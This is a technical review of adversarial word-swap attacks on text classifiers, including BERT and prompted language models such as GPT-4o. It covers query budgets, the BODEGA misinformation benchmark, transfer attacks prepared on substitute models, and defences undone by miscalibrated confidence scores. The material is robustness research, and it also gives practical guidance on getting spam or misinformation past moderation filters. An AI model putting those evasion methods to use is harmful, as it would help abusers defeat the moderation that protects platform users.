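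Low success rates for TextFooler don't make these classifiers safe. ROCKET fooled the tweet classifier on 72% of texts with about 19 queries each, few enough that an abusive commenter could plausibly try them by hand. BERT-Attack beat ROCKET on three of the five datasets in the table, but it used 7 to 72 times as many queries across all five.

### Does a real adversary get that many tries?

There is a good argument for reporting worst-case accuracy. An adversary needs only one version of a message that gets past the classifier, and can use a program to search for it. A spammer can then send that version to thousands of people who use the same filter, so even a long search may be worthwhile. Average accuracy over random edits would badly understate this danger.

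The argument assumes that the adversary can complete the search, which the feedback, tries and cost entries in the form help to check.

In *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024) acknowledge that platforms currently reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation, but think European regulation may change this. Hiding confidence scores makes searches longer, as the label-only attacks showed, but it doesn't stop them, and ROCKET uses no scores at all.

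A rate limit of 100 queries per text is too low for TextFooler to attack an average Yelp review, but ROCKET averaged only 19 queries on tweets. The same limit can therefore protect long texts well but do very little for short ones. It also has to apply per person rather than per account, since someone with ten accounts would otherwise get ten times as many queries.

Delaying a platform's decisions would mostly hinder adversaries with only one account. If each query took an hour to answer, 827 queries made one after another would take 34 days. But TextFooler could submit all the shortened reviews for its word ranking at once and then, for each word in turn, all the synonyms at once. With enough accounts, an adversary could finish a typical review with 21 changed words in about a day.

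If each try carries the same independent risk b of an account ban, the chance that the account is still active after q tries is (1 − b)^q.

| Risk of a ban per try | Survives 19 tries | Survives 100 tries | Survives 827 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 44% |
| 1% | 83% | 37% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 14% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The risks are invented, but they show why the number of queries matters. With a 1% risk per try, an attack that needs 19 tries is practical, while one that needs 827 would almost certainly get the account banned. Real bans would probably depend on earlier offences, which makes long searches from a single account even harder. Bans matter less to someone who can easily open new accounts or test spam on a private mailbox.

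An adversary can avoid all four obstacles by practising on a different classifier. *VertAttack* tested this on film reviews with three classifiers, which averaged 86% accuracy on unedited reviews.

| Attack | Average accuracy, searching on the target itself | Average accuracy, searching on another classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 9.5% | 66.5% |
| VertAttack | 15.7% | 47.0% |

BERT-Attack lowers the target's accuracy by 77 points when it can query the target directly, but by only 20 when it has to develop its edits on a different classifier. VertAttack still lowers accuracy by 39 points in the second case, probably because its edits rely less on the quirks of one model. Researchers had trained these classifiers for the same task, which makes developing edits on a substitute easier than it would be for an outsider without a platform's moderation data.

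Direct evidence of what attackers do is limited. Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 security study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that people promoting illicit products online used simple tricks instead of the complicated methods in research papers. The disguised spellings that Le and colleagues collected for ANTHRO also show that people alter words in ways others can read. These findings suggest testing easy, obvious edits first, though a better-equipped adversary might still use an automated search.

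Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender has a large advantage when the adversary has to act first, because the defender can then train a new model on examples of the attack. A spammer who sends one successful message to thousands of people supplies such examples. An adversary who can keep querying the new model may find another error, so a single measurement of accuracy can't show who would win over several rounds.

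### BODEGA: a test built around misinformation

Przybyła and colleagues based their benchmark, BODEGA, on an adversary who wants to get unreliable content past a filter. BODEGA has four tasks, each with two labels and 400 to 416 texts to attack. The researchers tested eight attacks on four classifiers: BiLSTM (a small, older network), BERT, and two versions of Google's Gemma language model with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

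Instead of setting a minimum similarity and measuring the loss of accuracy, BODEGA gives each edited text a score:

score = C × S × L

C is 1 if the classifier's label changed and 0 if it didn't. S is a language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how similar the two texts are in meaning. L measures how similar their spelling is:

L = 1 − (number of character edits / length of the longer text)

A failed attack scores 0, and the final score is the average over all texts. On the fact-checking task, for example, BERT-Attack changed 83% of the labels, with an average S of 0.72 and an average L of 0.95. Multiplying the three gives 0.57, which matches the published score.

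The table shows the best attack on each task, averaged over the four classifiers.

| Task | What the classifier should catch | Best attack | Score | Labels changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | Articles from strongly partisan sources | BERT-Attack | 0.56 | 90% | 910 |
| Propaganda | Sentences that use a propaganda technique | Genetic attack | 0.49 | 84% | 887 |
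| Fact checking | Claims that the supplied evidence refutes | BERT-Attack | 0.57 | 83% | 153 |
| Rumours | Twitter threads that begin with a rumour | BERT-Attack | 0.25 | 62% | 860 |

On the propaganda task, BERT-Attack scored 0.46, close to the genetic attack's score, with only 76 queries. TextFooler changed between 46% and 77% of the labels across the four tasks but never had the highest score.

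The column for changed labels includes attacks that corrected a classifier's original error, so it doesn't measure the loss of accuracy. Such corrections were probably common for propaganda, where the classifiers' F1 scores were only 0.49 to 0.68 before the attack.

L also gives higher scores to smaller changes, so a well-written paraphrase would score poorly even if it made the same false claim. This makes L less suited to judging an adversary who is free to rewrite the text.

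A second version of the test matches the adversary's goal more closely. It attacks only unreliable texts that the classifier originally caught, and it counts an attack as successful only if the classifier then accepts the text. These are the scores of the best attack in that version.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
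| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Rumour detection looked the most robust task when any change of label counted, with an attack score of 0.20 against BERT. The score rose to 0.39 when the attack had to get rumours accepted. For fact checking, the score against BERT fell instead, from 0.53 to 0.41. As with TextFooler on fake news, the overall figure doesn't show how hard each kind of error is to cause.

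Przybyła and colleagues also read the 20 highest-scoring edits for each task from BERT-Attack's runs against BiLSTM, and judged that 82.5% of the 80 texts kept enough of the original meaning. All 20 propaganda texts and 19 of the 20 partisan news texts did, but only 15 for fact checking and 12 for rumours. In one fact-checking failure, the attack changed "1986 film" to "1987 film", which made a true claim false. Because these were the highest-scoring edits, the share for all successful attacks is probably lower than 82.5%.

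The BODEGA benchmark still gives the adversary confidence scores and unlimited queries. It also allows edits to everything the classifier reads, including other people's replies to a rumour and the evidence in fact checking. Przybyła and colleagues defend allowing these edits by noting that someone can post replies from anonymous accounts or alter Wikipedia, a common source of evidence. But adding a reply is easier than rewriting someone else's, so the rumour results may overstate what an outsider can do. Task 6 of CheckThat! 2024, an evaluation exercise on misinformation, used an expanded version of BODEGA to compare attacks.

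Human review would also change the threat. Przybyła and colleagues recommend using classifiers to decide which texts moderators check first, but not to make the final decision. Moderators would notice many of the edits in the texts they checked, but a successful attack could move a text to the back of the queue.

The researchers also conclude that newer, larger language models are often easier to attack than BERT, by up to 27%. That figure comes from fact checking, where the score rose from 0.41 for BERT to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. On propaganda and rumours the score rose by only 0.03 and 0.05, and on partisan news Gemma 7B was by far the hardest model to attack. When any change of label counted as a success, Gemma 7B was also harder to attack than BERT on propaganda, with a score of 0.44 against 0.50.

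The small differences are weak evidence because the second version of the test uses only part of each dataset. Only about 29% of the sentences in the propaganda dataset contain propaganda, so this version probably tested fewer than 125 of those. The researchers also trained the Gemma models with a method that adjusts only a small share of a model's parameters, so those models differed from BERT in more than size.

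## Repeat the test on current models and with defences

Most of the best-known accuracy collapses were measured on BERT, which dates from 2018, and on two smaller, older networks, WordCNN and WordLSTM. Researchers had trained each model for a single labelling task and added no defence. BERT's fall to 6.6% accuracy on Yelp therefore doesn't show what the same attack would do to a newer classifier, or to BERT after training to resist such attacks.

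The result isn't obsolete either. Wang and Lin write that many companies still use models like BERT because they are small, cheap and accurate, although they give no usage figures. A company that needs a classifier in 2026 can also train a larger language model on labelled examples or prompt one for a label. Researchers have attacked all of these options, but most of the models they tested are at least a year old.

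| Kind of classifier | Models that researchers have attacked directly |
|---|---|
| Small networks | WordCNN, WordLSTM |
| BERT and its relatives, trained for the task | BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa |
| Newer embedding models, trained for the task | BGE-M3 |
| Language models trained for the task | Gemma 2B and 7B, Qwen2.5 |
| Language models given only a prompt | LLaMA 2, Vicuna, Gemma 3, GPT-4o |
| Flagship language models released in 2026 | None in the experiments described here |

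### How much the best defences helped

Wang and Lin's benchmark compares eight defences on six datasets. SST2 and MR contain film-review sentences, MRPC tests whether two sentences mean the same, SciTail tests whether one sentence follows from another, and the other two contain multiple-choice questions that need common sense. Wang and Lin attacked the full test sets instead of samples, using TextFooler and TextBugger with TextAttack's default settings.

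The best defence was usually a form of high-temperature training. During training, this method takes the raw score the classifier computes for each label and divides it by a large number, called the temperature, before confidences are calculated. The temperature here was about 10. The table shows accuracy under attack without a defence and with TTSO++, Wang and Lin's own version of this method.

| Texts and classifier | Clean accuracy, no defence | TextFooler, no defence | TextFooler, TTSO++ | TextBugger, no defence | TextBugger, TTSO++ |
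|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, BERT | 91.54% | 6.59% | 43.27% | 28.08% | 53.27% |
| SST2, DeBERTa | 95.22% | 8.57% | 56.07% | 39.65% | 66.23% |
| SST2, BGE-M3 | 93.36% | 6.59% | 47.61% | 38.00% | 58.05% |
| MRPC, BERT | 84.40% | 2.32% | 42.49% | 3.25% | 40.92% |
| SciTail, BERT | 92.80% | 44.45% | 54.47% | 32.22% | 49.86% |

Using a newer model didn't help on its own. BGE-M3 has about five times as many parameters as BERT, yet TextFooler reduced both to 6.59% accuracy on SST2. The TTSO++ defence seems to help a lot, and it changed clean accuracy by only about a point in either direction. But even in the best result on SST2, DeBERTa's accuracy under attack was almost 40 points below its clean accuracy.

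Older defences achieved much less. Several of them train the classifier on small, harmful changes to the numbers that represent its words. On SST2, the best of these raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 8.57% to 11.04%. PGD, one of these defences, made training RoBERTa on SST2 take 6.3 times as long, while TTSO++ made it take 1.1 times as long.

TTSO++ differs from ordinary high-temperature training by raising the temperature slightly when the model is unsure:

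T = 10 + 0.5 × H

H is the entropy of the model's confidences, which is 0 when all the confidence is on one label and about 0.69 when it is split equally between two. On a two-label task, the temperature therefore stays between 10 and 10.35. TTSO++ beat the fixed temperature by up to about four points, but the published tables show no spread over repeated training runs. Because the temperature changes so little, some of that gain may be chance.

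The size of the drop also depends on the task. On one of the common-sense datasets, TextFooler lowered undefended RoBERTa's accuracy only from 71.24% to 57.98%. It made about 16 queries per question, compared with about 89 per sentence on SST2, so the smaller drop may be partly due to a shorter search.

Both attacks in the benchmark are old. Wang and Lin point out that TextAttack includes only attacks developed before 2021 and OpenAttack, another widely used toolkit, stops at 2020. A high score on the benchmark is evidence of robustness against the attacks it uses, but a newer attack might find errors that they miss or find the same errors with fewer queries.

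### An attack that prepares its swaps in advance

*Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) describes one such newer attack, which does most of its searching before it is given the review it has to change. First, a modified TextFooler attacks many IMDB film reviews and records which word swaps change the label. Each swap scores higher the more damage it does and the more often it works, and lower the more it changes the meaning. The final attack tries the highest-scoring swaps on a new review, then restores any word it didn't need to change.

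Against BERT, this attack succeeded on 99.70% of reviews, with an average of 27.49 queries and 5.35% of the words changed. That query count excludes the preparation. Enhos and colleagues describe collecting 100 successful attacks on each of 100 reviews for each of 200 common words, two million in total. They also trained the attack on 2,000 further reviews before measuring this result.

An adversary could prepare the attack on another model, where the owner of the real classifier wouldn't see it. Enhos and colleagues tested this using swaps collected from a similar model, without preparing on the target. The attack succeeded on 97.73% of reviews, with about 31 queries each. Swaps collected from BERT also fooled WordCNN and a small recurrent network on more than 96% of reviews. The researchers didn't test a large language model, and they trained their BERT classifier on only 1,000 reviews,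 which may have made it easier to fool.

The query counts are also hard to compare with those in other papers. TextFooler needed 107 queries per review in this experiment, but 1,134 in Jin and colleagues' test on the same kind of review. Just ranking the words of an average IMDB review would take more than 107 queries, so the two experiments must have used different texts, settings or counting rules.

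Five English teachers then labelled 100 of the edited texts and chose the original sentiment 95.6% of the time. They rated similarity to the originals at only 3.6 out of 5 and often called the writing clunky or unnatural. Most of these attacks therefore caused real classifier errors, but they didn't produce good paraphrases.

### Distorted confidence scores can hide errors

A defence can also score well by disrupting the attack's search without making the classifier more robust. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* without changing any of a classifier's predicted labels.

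They changed only how the classifier turns its raw scores into confidences. For a label c with raw score l_c, the confidence at temperature T is:

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

The sum runs over all labels i. Dividing every raw score by the same positive number doesn't change which score is highest, so the predicted label is the same at any temperature. The classifier therefore mislabels the same edited texts at every temperature.

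Suppose a review has raw scores of 4 for "negative" and 0 for "positive", and deleting "dreadful" lowers the 4 to 2.5. At a temperature of 1, the confidence in "negative" falls from 0.982 to 0.924, and this drop shows that the word matters. At a temperature of 0.1, both confidences are so close to 1 that a computer working with seven digits stores them as exactly 1. The word's importance score is then 0, the same as for a word that doesn't matter.

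TextFooler can then no longer rank the words properly. Losing the ranking alone can make a fragile classifier look fairly robust, as in Jin and colleagues' test with random word order. Distorted scores also make it harder to choose the most promising swap at each position.

Raina and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa on MR, where its clean accuracy was 88.96%. They made the model extremely overconfident. Then, acting as the attacker, they corrected the confidence scores in a copy of the model by choosing the temperature that best matched them to the true labels of some unedited texts. They ran each attack on the corrected copy and submitted the resulting texts to the overconfident model.

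| Attack | Accuracy with ordinary scores | Accuracy with overconfident scores | Accuracy after the attacker corrects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |

Under TextFooler, overconfidence appeared to triple the model's accuracy, and the correction removed the entire gain.

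Extremely low confidence caused a similar but smaller illusion. The simple correction didn't remove it, so Raina and colleagues searched directly for the temperature at which an attack was most effective. This brought accuracy under TextFooler back down from 20.98% to 17.82%.

Researchers can create this illusion by accident. One published training method, designed to make models more robust, rescales every training update to the same length. Raina and colleagues found that this step made DeBERTa assign almost total confidence to nearly every answer. The model's accuracy under TextFooler appeared to be 56.54%, but fell to 18.36% once they corrected the scores. Adding the same step to ordinary training, with no defence, raised the apparent accuracy to 47.22%.

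The correction requires the raw scores, or confidences precise enough to recover them. An outsider who sees only "100%" after every query can't rescale the scores, so distorting them may slow a real adversary down, much as hiding them would. Label-only attacks don't use the scores, so they are a useful second check.

### What this means for the benchmark

High-temperature training, the most successful method in Wang and Lin's benchmark, can cause this kind of overconfidence. If training divides the raw scores by 10, the model can learn raw scores about ten times as large to offset the division. Using the trained model without that division then pushes its confidences close to 0 or 1.

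Raina and colleagues proposed high-temperature training as a real defence and measured its benefit after correcting the scores. With a training temperature of 200, DeBERTa's accuracy on MR rose from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug, which edits characters. The method therefore does make errors harder to find, though by much less than the benchmark scores indicate.

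For the same model, texts and attack, Wang and Lin report a rise from 9.94% to 49.44% with TTSO++, a gain of about 40 points compared with eight in the corrected test. They don't describe correcting the confidence scores. The two teams used different temperatures and training procedures, so the 32-point difference doesn't measure the size of the illusion. But until someone repeats the benchmark with corrected scores, its results for high-temperature training are best read as upper limits.

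### Test a defence with an attack adapted to it

As a general rule, researchers must test a defence with an attack designed to get around it. A standard attack shows only how the defence performs against someone who doesn't adjust to it.

Enhos and colleagues' defence looks for replacement words from their list of harmful swaps, changes them back in several versions of the text, and takes a majority vote on the label. It reached F1 scores between 88.4 and 97.4 on texts produced by four older attacks. But this test was incomplete, because the attacks were run on the undefended classifier and none queried the defended system to look for swaps it would miss.

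Such swaps should be easy to find, because the defence caught only 22.1% of the changed words. It scored 99.4 against the researchers' own attack, but that attack uses the same list of swaps, so the score is weak evidence of how the defence would do against an adversary with a different list.

The right adaptation depends on how the defence works. These are reasonable starting points.

| What the defence does | How to adapt the attack |
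|---|---|
| Changes the confidence scores | Correct the scores, and also run a label-only attack |
| Replaces words at random before classifying, as Hauser and colleagues' defence does | Query the complete system several times per edit and average the answers |
| Reverses known harmful swaps | Search for swaps that aren't on the list |
| Trains the classifier on synonyms | Add other edits, such as misspellings and punctuation |

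High accuracy after a serious attempt to break the defence is much better evidence of robustness than high accuracy against a toolkit's default attack.

### Attacks run directly on language models

Wang and Lin left prompted language models out of their benchmark because the ones they tried were less accurate on unedited texts. Llama 3 8B labelled 89.46% of SST2 sentences correctly, compared with 91.54% for BERT. This reason applies less to stronger models, and a test can still be fair when a model starts with lower accuracy, as long as the paper reports that accuracy alongside the result.

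In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked three language models directly, using only the labels the models returned. The LBA attack first replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes. It then restores as many original words as it can and uses the remaining queries to look for a version with fewer changes, a meaning closer to the original and better grammar. The limit was 50 queries for each MR sentence and 200 for each Yelp review.

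| Model | Success on MR | Words changed on MR | Success on Yelp | Words changed on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.66% | 14.03% | 97.13% | 8.15% |
| LLaMA 2 | 89.58% | 14.88% | 63.11% | 12.94% |
| Vicuna | 96.61% | 11.37% | 74.69% | 9.76% |
| GPT-4o | 71.68% | 19.78% | 50.74% | 22.31% |

GPT-4o was the hardest model to fool and required the most changes, about 34 words in an average-length Yelp review, compared with about 12 for BERT. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4o correctly labels 91.5% of unedited MR texts and 98.4% of unedited Yelp reviews. If the version attacked was equally accurate before the attack, its accuracy fell to about 26% on MR and 48% on Yelp, which are large drops but smaller than BERT's.

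It isn't clear which model was attacked. The paper gives the version as "GPT-4o-mini-tts", which is a text-to-speech model in OpenAI's smaller GPT-4o mini line, so the name may be a mistake.

The success rates also depend heavily on the random first step. All the label-only attacks in the comparison share this step, and Guo and colleagues report one success rate for all of them. The rest of the search improves the edited text but doesn't affect whether the attack counts as successful. The table therefore shows how often swapping many words for synonyms at once changes a model's answer, even if the swaps also change the meaning. One edit that changed LLaMA 2's answer turned a restaurant's "top notch" service into "top buttocks". Readers would certainly notice, but most would probably still take the review as positive.

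Limiting edits changes the results a lot. When Liang and colleagues allowed 100 queries and limited the share of changed words, their best attack succeeded on only 9.7% of Yelp reviews against BERT, 16.1% against a prompted Qwen2.5 and 39.8% against a prompted Gemma 3. Both prompted models were easier to fool than BERT, whereas in Guo and colleagues' Yelp test all three language models were harder to fool than BERT. These results, like the mixed results for Gemma in BODEGA, do not support a general rule that larger or newer models are more robust.

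### Reusing texts made to fool BERT

Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on the edited texts from LBA that BERT had misclassified, and measured how often GPT-4o still gave them the original label. This is similar to running a new model on AdvGLUE, because they did not search for edits that cause errors in GPT-4o itself.

| Texts | GPT-4o on the originals | GPT-4o on texts that fooled BERT | Words changed |
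|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5% | 66.2% | 14.03% |
| AG news | 89.4% | 87.4% | 14.30% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 94.7% | 8.15% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 91.9% | 4.21% |

On Yelp, GPT-4o correctly labelled 94.7% of the texts made to fool BERT, but attacking GPT-4o directly succeeded on about half of the reviews. A paper that tested only reused texts could conclude that GPT-4o is almost immune. The direct attack searched for GPT-4o's own errors, but it also made far heavier edits, so the search alone doesn't explain the gap.

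The 66.2% on MR covers only successful attacks on BERT, so it isn't GPT-4o's accuracy over a whole test set. It also isn't strictly comparable with the 91.5% unless both figures cover the same sentences. Attacks normally skip sentences that BERT already gets wrong, and GPT-4o may find those harder too. Its accuracy on the original versions of the attacked sentences could therefore be above 91.5%, which would make the real drop larger than 25 points.

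The drop could mean that the edits changed the sentiment, in which case GPT-4o was right to change its answer and BERT may have been right too. Or the sentences may still have their original sentiment, in which case the edits fool GPT-4o as well as BERT. Guo and colleagues favour the first explanation, since they use GPT-4o to judge whether an attack preserved the meaning. Someone studying whether attacks transfer between models could read the same drop as evidence for the second.

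The AG News result partly fits the first explanation. LBA changed about the same share of words there, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only two points. A news item has many clues to its topic, while the sentiment of a single sentence can depend on one or two words. That dependence could also make short reviews easier to attack without changing their sentiment, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

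Guo and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to label edited versions of 50 MR sentences. On average, the volunteers gave LBA's edits the original label 70.4% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 66.2%. The researchers conclude that LBA fools BERT while preserving the meaning. This overstates the MR result, since the volunteers disagreed with the original label almost 30% of the time. The claim is much more convincing on IMDB, where they chose the original label 90.6% of the time.

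The human result isn't enough to explain why GPT-4o's accuracy fell on MR. The volunteers read texts from a search with 100 queries instead of 50, and they read only 50 sentences, so the margin of error is about 13 points. The paper also doesn't report how accurately people labelled the original sentences. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, people labelled 88.8% of unedited reviews correctly, so some of the volunteers' disagreement probably wasn't caused by the edits.

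Even if people and GPT-4o labelled the same texts, similar average accuracy wouldn't show whether they made errors on the same ones. Suppose people give the original label to 70 of 100 edited texts and GPT-4o gives it to 66. If GPT-4o mislabels all 30 texts that people mislabel, only four of its errors are on texts that people label correctly. If it mislabels none of those 30, all 34 of its errors are on texts that people label correctly.

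To find out, researchers could have several people label each original and its edited version, and keep only the pairs where most people chose the original label both times. They could then test GPT-4o on the edited texts in those pairs. If it labelled nearly all of them correctly, the 66.2% would mostly reflect edits that changed the sentiment or made it unclear. If it still got many wrong, edits made for BERT would be a real problem for GPT-4o too.
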